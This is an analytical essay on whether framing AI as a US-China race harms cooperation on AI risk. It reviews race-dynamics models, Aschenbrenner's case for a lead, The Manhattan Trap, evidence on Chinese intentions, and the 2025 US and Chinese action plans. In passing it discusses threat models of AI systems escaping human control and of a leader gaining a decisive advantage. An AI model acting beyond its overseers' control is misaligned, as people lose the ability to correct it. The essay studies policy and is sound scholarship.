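# The critique that "AI dominance" rhetoric undermines international cooperation on AI risk

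## The race narrative and its first critics, 2016 to 2024

Since 2025 the United States has had a stated policy of "AI dominance", meaning unchallenged global leadership in artificial intelligence. The White House set out the policy that July in a document titled *Winning the Race*. Some AI safety researchers argue that describing AI as a race the United States must win alienates partners, weakens the people in China who argue for caution, and blocks agreements on dangers that threaten both countries. Defenders of racing answer that the contest is real, that an authoritarian state could win it, and that the country in front is best placed to insist on safety.

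The dispute predates the policy. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. Early in 2019 the White House launched the American AI Initiative. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts these events and argues that the "AI arms race" narrative misjudges the risks and adds new ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies later promoted the narrative in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings.

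### Terms

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. Winning usually means being the first to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, so both can end up less safe even though neither planned an attack.

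### Three claims

Critics of race framing tend to run three claims together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The descriptive claim is that China is not racing to superintelligence. Evidence for or against it can come from budgets, chip allocations, party documents and the projects that Chinese laboratories pursue. This evidence cannot settle the question permanently, because a government can hide a crash programme or start one later.

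The critique's causal claim, that the rhetoric itself harms cooperation, is the hardest to establish because the rhetoric comes alongside other things that would sour relations anyway: the dispute over Taiwan, military rivalry, and US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and other countries. Useful evidence has to separate the effects of the rhetoric from the effects of these. A Chinese official citing an American speech to justify a decision would be some evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if talks stalled after a change of tone while US policy stayed the same.

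The strategic claim is that racing is a bad bet even for the leader. Whether this is true depends on the odds of controlling a superintelligence built in a hurry, whether a lead would survive espionage, and what a nuclear power would do if it were losing the race. Nobody can observe these yet, so people argue from models, war games and history.

Either claim could be true without the other. China might be racing as fast as it can for reasons unrelated to American speeches, and racing might still be a bad bet for both countries. Or the rhetoric might ruin every negotiation while the leading country's gamble succeeds.

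### What enmity does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is an early formal treatment of the strategic claim. It examines how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. The report became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to recklessness, and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

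A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI. At *e* = 1 a rival's triumph is as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer catastrophe to losing.)

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, the level at which no team gains by changing its own safety alone is

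*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if µ is at least *e* × *n*.

Suppose there are two teams, µ = 1, enmity is at its maximum, and both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which is 0.8 here, so the team gains 0.008. But the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and neither team can improve its own position by being more careful.

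Now lower the enmity to 0.5. At full safety a cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, so nobody has a reason to start. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

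The risk of disaster rises with enmity in every column, but by very different amounts. Between enmity 0.5 and 1, it rises by 50 percentage points when the teams are ignorant, but only by about 11 when each knows its own strength, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks even at enmity 0.5. Adding teams usually increases the risk, which is 80% with five ignorant teams at full enmity.

The table also shows that knowledge of capabilities makes the outcome more dangerous than complete ignorance does, a problem for anyone who hopes openness will make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but they admit that secrecy about capabilities can make that trust harder to build.

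The model does not show that rhetoric causes anything. It treats enmity, *e*, as a fixed number that is the same for every team, and does not explain where it comes from. A speech about winning might raise enmity, or it might only reflect enmity that already exists, in which case a politer speech would leave *e* unchanged. The model also assumes that the race has one finish line and that crossing it changes everything, which is a large part of what critics of race framing dispute.

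### Rhetoric as a risk of its own

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) addresses what the Oxford model leaves out. It separates the risks of talking about a race, the risks of running one, and the risks of somebody winning. Both Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had discussed the Oxford model with its makers.

Race rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is seriously racing, because a government that hears a rival vow to win has a reason to prepare against losing (the security dilemma). An actual race adds incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict. Victory would also concentrate power in the winner's hands, which would be a problem even if the winning AI worked perfectly. Better safety engineering might make a race less deadly, but it would not constrain what the winner does afterwards.

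In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambitions. Their critique rested on the claim that the rhetoric itself undermines international cooperation. They supported this claim by reasoning about incentives, and nobody had measured the rhetoric's effect on any negotiation.

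They proposed other ways to talk about the same technology. One was "AI for global benefit", language used at the United Nations telecommunications agency's 2017 summit and by several industry bodies. Another was "cooperation for safe AI". They gave the example of self-driving cars, which would all be safer if their makers pooled data on accidents and near misses across as many road conditions as possible. Testing the cars may cost more than inventing them did. The most ambitious proposal was a "CERN for AI", an idea from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which countries would do the research jointly and share the results with the world, as physicists do at CERN, the European laboratory.

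The car example is persuasive for car companies, which can share accident data without giving away what they compete on, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for two militaries. A commenter on the online essay *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, which takes up the proposal, made the related point that nations could still fall into an arms race even if most researchers collaborated.

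Other writers disputed the idea of a single AI race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many arms races in AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine and no single contest could decide who leads in it. In a set of slides titled *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) also described countries competing over talent, business applications and emerging markets, with different leaders in each, and considered some of that competition healthy. But he worried that a race to AGI might be different if people came to believe that it could not have many winners and that the leader could become unassailable.

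### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

By 2024 many people held that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the fullest statement of it that June in a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that democracies must therefore get it first (Aschenbrenner 2024).

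He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He argues that with superintelligence, billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors. He also thinks China can still compete, because it can make adequate chips, builds power plants much faster than the United States, and can steal the algorithms from American laboratories whose security is poor.

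Aschenbrenner's argument is more than a call to arms because he takes the safety problem seriously. He expects the period in which AI systems improve themselves to be extremely dangerous, and he wants a lead because it would give the leading country time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, a country could stop for six months to check that its systems are trustworthy, or move much of its computing power from making them stronger to making them safe. If its lead were only two months, it could do neither and would go "no holds barred" through the most dangerous stretch. In the Oxford model, the country with the two-year lead corresponds to a team so far in front that it can take full safety precautions and still win.

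Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would also give the United States bargaining power. He calls an early treaty fanciful because cheating would bring a much larger gain than it did under the arms control deals of the 1980s. Those deals left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so either could gain little by secretly building more. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would, in his view, be more like a world without nuclear weapons, where the first to cheat would gain a decisive advantage. He would therefore have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

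He takes this plan from nuclear history, which only partly fits it. The nonproliferation regime mostly bound countries that did not have the bomb. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own weapon three years later.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner in December with *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted his premises for the sake of argument, assuming that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. They then asked what a race would look like under these assumptions.

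Katzke and Futerman argue that if an American superintelligence project were about to neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would face a threat to its existence and have grounds for war. It could attack the data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Stealing the research would erase the American lead, and if China couldn't steal it, force would be its only remaining option. They see only three cases in which China would not attack. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could still win, which would mean the race was too close to leave any safety margin.

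This last point seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to make China desperate. He partly concedes this when he writes of "last-ditch" attempts at sabotage and expects tremendous incentives for a first strike. He proposes offering the deal before that happens, but China would have to believe an offer from a country about to become all-powerful.

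The same premises also make loss of control a greater danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they observe that an AI able to overwhelm any military would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. For one country to get that far ahead, progress would have to be extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. The remaining danger is to politics within the winning country. Whoever runs the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would hold the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country holds over foreigners. The public would also have no chance to object to a race that a few people run quickly and in secret. Both problems make it hard to defend liberal democracy by racing.

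They conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make restraint the best choice in every case.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above one in nine. Even quite poor verification could therefore be enough. They think verification could be fairly good, because giant data centres are visible from space, though they note that training spread over many sites, or more efficient algorithms, would make a project easier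 to hide.

The argument's weak spot is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman chose that number, and their whole conclusion depends on it. If the payoff is 9, a state needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If it is above 10, no assurance is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. Aschenbrenner plainly thinks the prize is enormous for a democracy with a comfortable lead. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think it is small, but they can cite little evidence for the war risk beyond strategic logic and a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force. Later papers, including *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), have taken the strategic claim further.

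### If the advantage is not decisive

Both sides in this exchange rely on the same premise, which may be false. Katzke and Futerman say it requires both a sudden leap in military capability and the power to stop a nuclear state from retaliating. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. There is also no threshold that a country wins by crossing a week before its rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the outcome depends on the size of the gap, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its systems stay nearly as good as American ones.

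If military gains from AI come gradually and spread between countries, as they did in the industrial revolution, Aschenbrenner's case for urgency fails, because a country could survive coming second. His objection to treaties fails too, since a country that cheated would no longer gain a decisive advantage. But the same assumption undercuts much of *The Manhattan Trap*. China would have no reason to bomb a data centre over a modest disadvantage, and slower progress would leave more time to learn how to control the systems. Critics who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive can argue that the race is pointless, but their assumption weakens the argument that it is suicidal.

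If the advantage is decisive, a great deal depends on what each government believes about the other. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would have held back by the same reasoning.

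The causal claim is strongest here, because a narrative that raises the estimate from 5% to 20% would help create the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses *Situational Awareness* of doing this. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with threats to all humanity in the twentieth century because narratives about defending the nation repeatedly prevailed over narratives about protecting the species. This history makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how much one manuscript or one president's speeches changed anyone's estimate of China, and the estimate might be correct.

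## Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that the race is largely a fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the usual American picture of China is wrong. He and Cave had warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could do harm by itself. The 2025 paper became a chapter in a Springer book in 2026.

### The argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which he says that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other, and that people in China talk about AI and competition in different terms. He concludes that the story of the two countries racing for supremacy "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

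Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that the stronger versions of the story that the US and China are racing come almost exclusively from the West, though one would expect to hear it from both countries if both were racing. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* describes the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Many of these actors gain from it through investment, looser regulation or influence. The fiction is dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders act on it, Chinese leaders may decide they have to race too.

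Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts more of the case for racing than his title suggests. He thinks AI may at some point speed up AI research so much that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But he disputes the claim that China is trying to reach that point first.

He also worries about confusion within governments. Some officials will want superintelligence. Others will think it is a fantasy but support many of the same policies, because they see AI as an ordinary strategic technology and want to stay ahead in it. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers within each country had held very different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

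Aschenbrenner can answer much of this because his argument is mainly about China a few years in the future. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes". Showing that China wasn't racing in 2025 therefore doesn't refute him, though it does count against people who say the race is already on and that it is too late to negotiate. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the rhetoric can start a race, his claim that there isn't one could eventually become false.

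### Who promoted the race, and what they wanted

Complaints about the uses of the story are older than his paper. In AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), the New York research group had already described technology companies and national security figures using the race to resist privacy and competition rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh's follow-up, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), traces this history from 2017 to 2025. He wrote it with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. Liu's companion article in Transformer gives these examples, among others:

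| Year | Who | Warning about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would put American firms behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, under Eric Schmidt | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls |
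| 2024 | A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests before release |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising on the Action Plan | Authoritarian Chinese AI might prevail | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. Military contractors invoked China just as directly. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Liu does not show that the warnings won these contracts. The Pentagon more than doubled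 its AI budget request between 2021 and 2024 and would have bought AI from some company anyway.

Export controls fit the pattern of companies chasing sales less well. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips in October 2022, and Liu, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces them to a small group of officials and researchers. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Several had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. Over the next few years, people in these circles came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate. Paul Triolo gives a similar account in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and blames this view of AGI for the zero-sum thinking that has since become dominant in Washington.

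Many of these people were worried about AI risk, and some of their money came from the same source as the critique's. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses all of this. The article criticizes the ideas of organizations that its own funder has funded, so the tie gives little reason to think Liu was writing to please the funder.

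### What a motive can show

Showing who benefits from a claim does not show that the claim is false. Burglary happens, for example, even though companies that sell burglar alarms have an incentive to exaggerate it.

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it. Suppose someone puts the chance that China is racing to AGI at 20%, and then hears an American AI company warn that it is. If the company would give the warning 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the listener should move only from 20% to about 22%. A thousand such warnings from companies with the same interest add little more, since the companies would mostly have said the same thing even if it were false. The listener should set aside most of the testimony and look at China directly.

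The 2017 story about Altman is the most damaging item in the history because he made a specific claim that somebody could check. One intelligence official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Most of the other warnings are forecasts or slogans, which are harder to disprove.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds some historical grounds for suspicion by comparing the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats. But claims that China isn't racing have to be discounted for self-interest too. Some of the best-informed people who make them work at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, which has an interest in cooperation. Liu also grants that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it.

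### Two different races

American officials do not agree on what winning means. Officials under Biden feared that China would reach AGI first. Several of Trump's senior advisers have doubted that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

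Sacks was describing a diffusion race, a contest to have the world use one's own chips, models and standards, rather than a race to build AGI first. *When the Chips Are Down* and its companion article separate the two because they lead to opposite policies. Selling a chip to China helps the opponent in an AGI race, but in a diffusion race it keeps a customer who might otherwise buy from Huawei.

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a September 2025 event in Washington where speakers expressed both views. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but wanted American technology out in the world. The administration was then preparing to let AMD and Nvidia sell some chips to China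 in return for 15% of the revenue. It later allowed Nvidia to ship its more powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's test for a race is whether two competitors are trying to win, and by that test it isn't obvious that even the US government has consistently been in an AGI race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is largely a fiction applies to the AGI race, not the diffusion race, in which China is clearly competing. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke make this point in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), an essay for The Wire China. They credit DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the world standard for open-source models, and they expect the Chinese government to keep supporting such models because they bring it goodwill and a worldwide base of developers.

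A country that lost a diffusion race would lose money and influence, but the winner could not disarm it. Countries therefore have much less reason to risk catastrophe to win one. In American politics, people tend to blur the distinction and use the fear of losing the AGI race to justify policies for the diffusion race.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The main Chinese policy document on AI is the AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread the technology through the economy. According to Liu, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without allowing any one country to dominate it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it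 may mean something much more modest than an American would.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough to reach it. Some prominent Chinese scientists think an AI will need a body to become generally intelligent, and China's investment in robots is consistent with that view.

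Liu also notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require. This is good evidence against a secret Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, since American companies are racing even though Washington has not centralized computing power either.

The gap in investment is large. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese AGI companies, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But comparing a start-up with the best-funded laboratory in the world exaggerates the difference. It leaves out state money and Alibaba, which can pay for its own research. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. It is unclear how much of that would go to anything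 resembling AGI.

A more basic problem with the evidence on spending is that it does little to show whether China doesn't want to race or wants to but can't. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, partly because of export controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that, in these circumstances, it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power and AGI. That may well be right, but it also lets supporters of export controls claim that the controls prevented a race.

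When the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in 2025, China declined to buy. This seems to distinguish unwillingness to race from inability, since the chips were available. The podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's Brian Tse, include the question of why a country in an all-out race would turn down chips. China may have done so because it expects a long race. Hass (2026), in the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, says that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. Buying H20s would help China's laboratories in the short term but hurt its chipmakers for longer. The refusal is therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI by, say, 2027, but much weaker evidence against a fifteen-year contest.

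The stated aims of Chinese companies weigh against Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. If the American race consists of companies with such goals, the Chinese companies should count as racers too. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly allows for this by calling the racers "predominantly" American. The Chinese companies have less money, but he and Loke say that Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western frontier performance. A country might stay close behind the leader without a national decision to race.

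Official language has also begun to change. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads the wording as cautious and uncommitted, which is fair, but the AI+ Initiative hadn't mentioned AGI at all. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and by November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was discussing an intelligence explosion as a threat to human survival. A country has to take AGI seriously before it will either race towards it or agree to stop.

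The evidence best supports a fairly narrow version of the descriptive claim, that as of 2026 the Chinese state has no visible crash programme to reach superintelligence before the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches much the same view, but adds the qualification "at any rate in public". The wider claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI is false.

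### What 81 official documents contain

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares how the United States, China and the European Union described the contest in 81 strategies, white papers and reports they published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each government's account as a story with a setting, characters and a plot.

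In the American narrative, the goal is to win the AI race, or at least not lose it, and China is the main challenger to US leadership and military superiority. The Chinese narrative is also competitive, with China catching up to and eventually surpassing the United States, the leading power, and becoming a global AI superpower by 2030. The Chinese documents differ in emphasis, focusing more on economic and social development and less on military uses, and they present AI mostly as a historic opportunity. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues conclude that their results reinforce expectations of an intensifying AI race.

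China had been writing for years in official documents about overtaking the United States in AI, which weakens the claim that Americans invented the rivalry. But Ó hÉigeartaigh aimed his charge at the "stronger forms" of the story, in which a country tries to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. Becoming an AI superpower by 2030 is a different goal. The study gives some indirect support to his charge against the stronger forms, because a government preparing for a decisive strategic advantage would probably write more about military power, though it might also keep such thoughts out of documents that foreigners can read.

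The study's conclusions are limited because its documents stop in mid-2023, months after ChatGPT appeared. They predate the AI+ Initiative, DeepSeek's breakthrough models and nearly all Chinese discussion of AGI.

### A fiction that could come true

The argument that the race narrative is self-fulfilling holds only if Americans act on an exaggerated picture of China and China responds by racing.

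There is decent evidence for the first. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares plunged and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says later analysis suggested that existing trends had made a model of that quality predictable. It warns that a government project could take catastrophic risks if its leaders wrongly believed they were in a close race. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order the day the model came out, so R1 can't have caused the decision, but it quickly became a justification for it.

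Evidence for the second is thin. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Action Plan came out. Sacks told Liu that a Chinese participant had said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits the mechanism that critics of race framing describe, and it came from somebody in a position to notice it. But it is only one remark, and it does not identify any decision that changed as a result.

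Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list more concrete obstacles to cooperation. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and American experts have said that export controls made it harder to work with China on governance. Race rhetoric may have been an indirect cause of these policies, but a government could have adopted them all simply because it distrusted China's military, without describing AI development as a race.

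The change in Chinese official language is just as hard to interpret. References to AGI and superintelligence became more common after American leaders had spent years talking about them, as the self-fulfilling account predicts. But the models also became much more capable over the same period, and Chinese officials could see that for themselves.

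## The 2025 Action Plan and the responses to it

AI dominance became official US policy on 23 January 2025, three days after Trump returned to office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define dominance, but it gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

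Less than three weeks later, the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China and dozens of other countries signed. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Vance also warned that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

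The American refusal to sign the Paris declaration is a poor example of the dominance policy blocking an agreement. Britain, which had no such policy, also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity and avoided hard questions about national security. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. The text dealt mainly with access, jobs and the environment, so an American signature would have added very little protection against dangerous AI.

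### What the Action Plan contains

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The three officials who signed the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. They want the United States and its allies to win this race as America won the space race.

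The officials use the language of total victory, but they are mostly describing a diffusion race, which is largely a contest over market share. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes this omission in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, one of the most detailed reviews from a writer worried about AI risk.

Under the plan, the government would help groups of companies export complete packages of chips, models, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The White House also wants allies to copy US export controls and not sell China goods that American firms are barred from selling there. Allies that make such sales could face tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

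The Action Plan argues that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7 and other international bodies have promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to push for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

The plan also contains a good deal about safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for back doors and censorship. The White House admits that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular output, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability (working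 out what happens inside a model) and control. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers.

The plan's reason for testing American models is partly competitive. Because the United States leads, according to the plan, the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This could also be a reason to warn those adversaries, since a Chinese laboratory that loses control of a model endangers Americans too. But the plan does not propose sharing findings with China.

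### China's plan, three days later

On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organization for international cooperation on AI. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) appeared, with 13 points. The two plans differ most in how they treat other countries:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Global dominance | AI as an "international public good" |
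| Other countries | Allies buy American technology and adopt US export controls | Leading countries help poorer ones with infrastructure, training and data |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence | Make the UN the "main channel" |
| Safety | Test frontier models for national security risks; fund research on interpretability and control | Assess risks, share information on threats, recognize each other's safety assessments |
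| Who does what | Named agencies for most tasks | Mostly general appeals to "all parties" |

China's language is much friendlier, but it commits China to very little. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz called the Chinese plan's section on safety "essentially content free". It would be a real step if countries recognized each other's safety assessments, but the plan does not specify which models they would assess, for which dangers, or what would happen if a model failed.

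The cooperative language also serves China's bid for influence. A Reuters report that Mowshowitz quotes described China as positioning itself as an alternative to the United States while the two "vie for influence". Li warned against AI becoming the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, an apparent reference to American efforts to hold China back. The Chinese plan's calls to remove "technology barriers" and share open-source models suit China, which is short of advanced chips and strong in open models. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to read these calls as a request that the leading country give away its advantages.

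Ó hÉigeartaigh, the best-known critic of the race narrative, holds a similar view of Beijing's motives. In a comment on the two plans, he wrote that Chinese leaders see AI as a source of economic strength and soft power, and that weakening trust in "a capricious US" gives them an easy opportunity. These motives don't make the offer insincere, since a government can want both influence and fewer accidents. But the offer would be better evidence that China wants to cooperate if it included a concession that China would find difficult, such as inspections of its laboratories.

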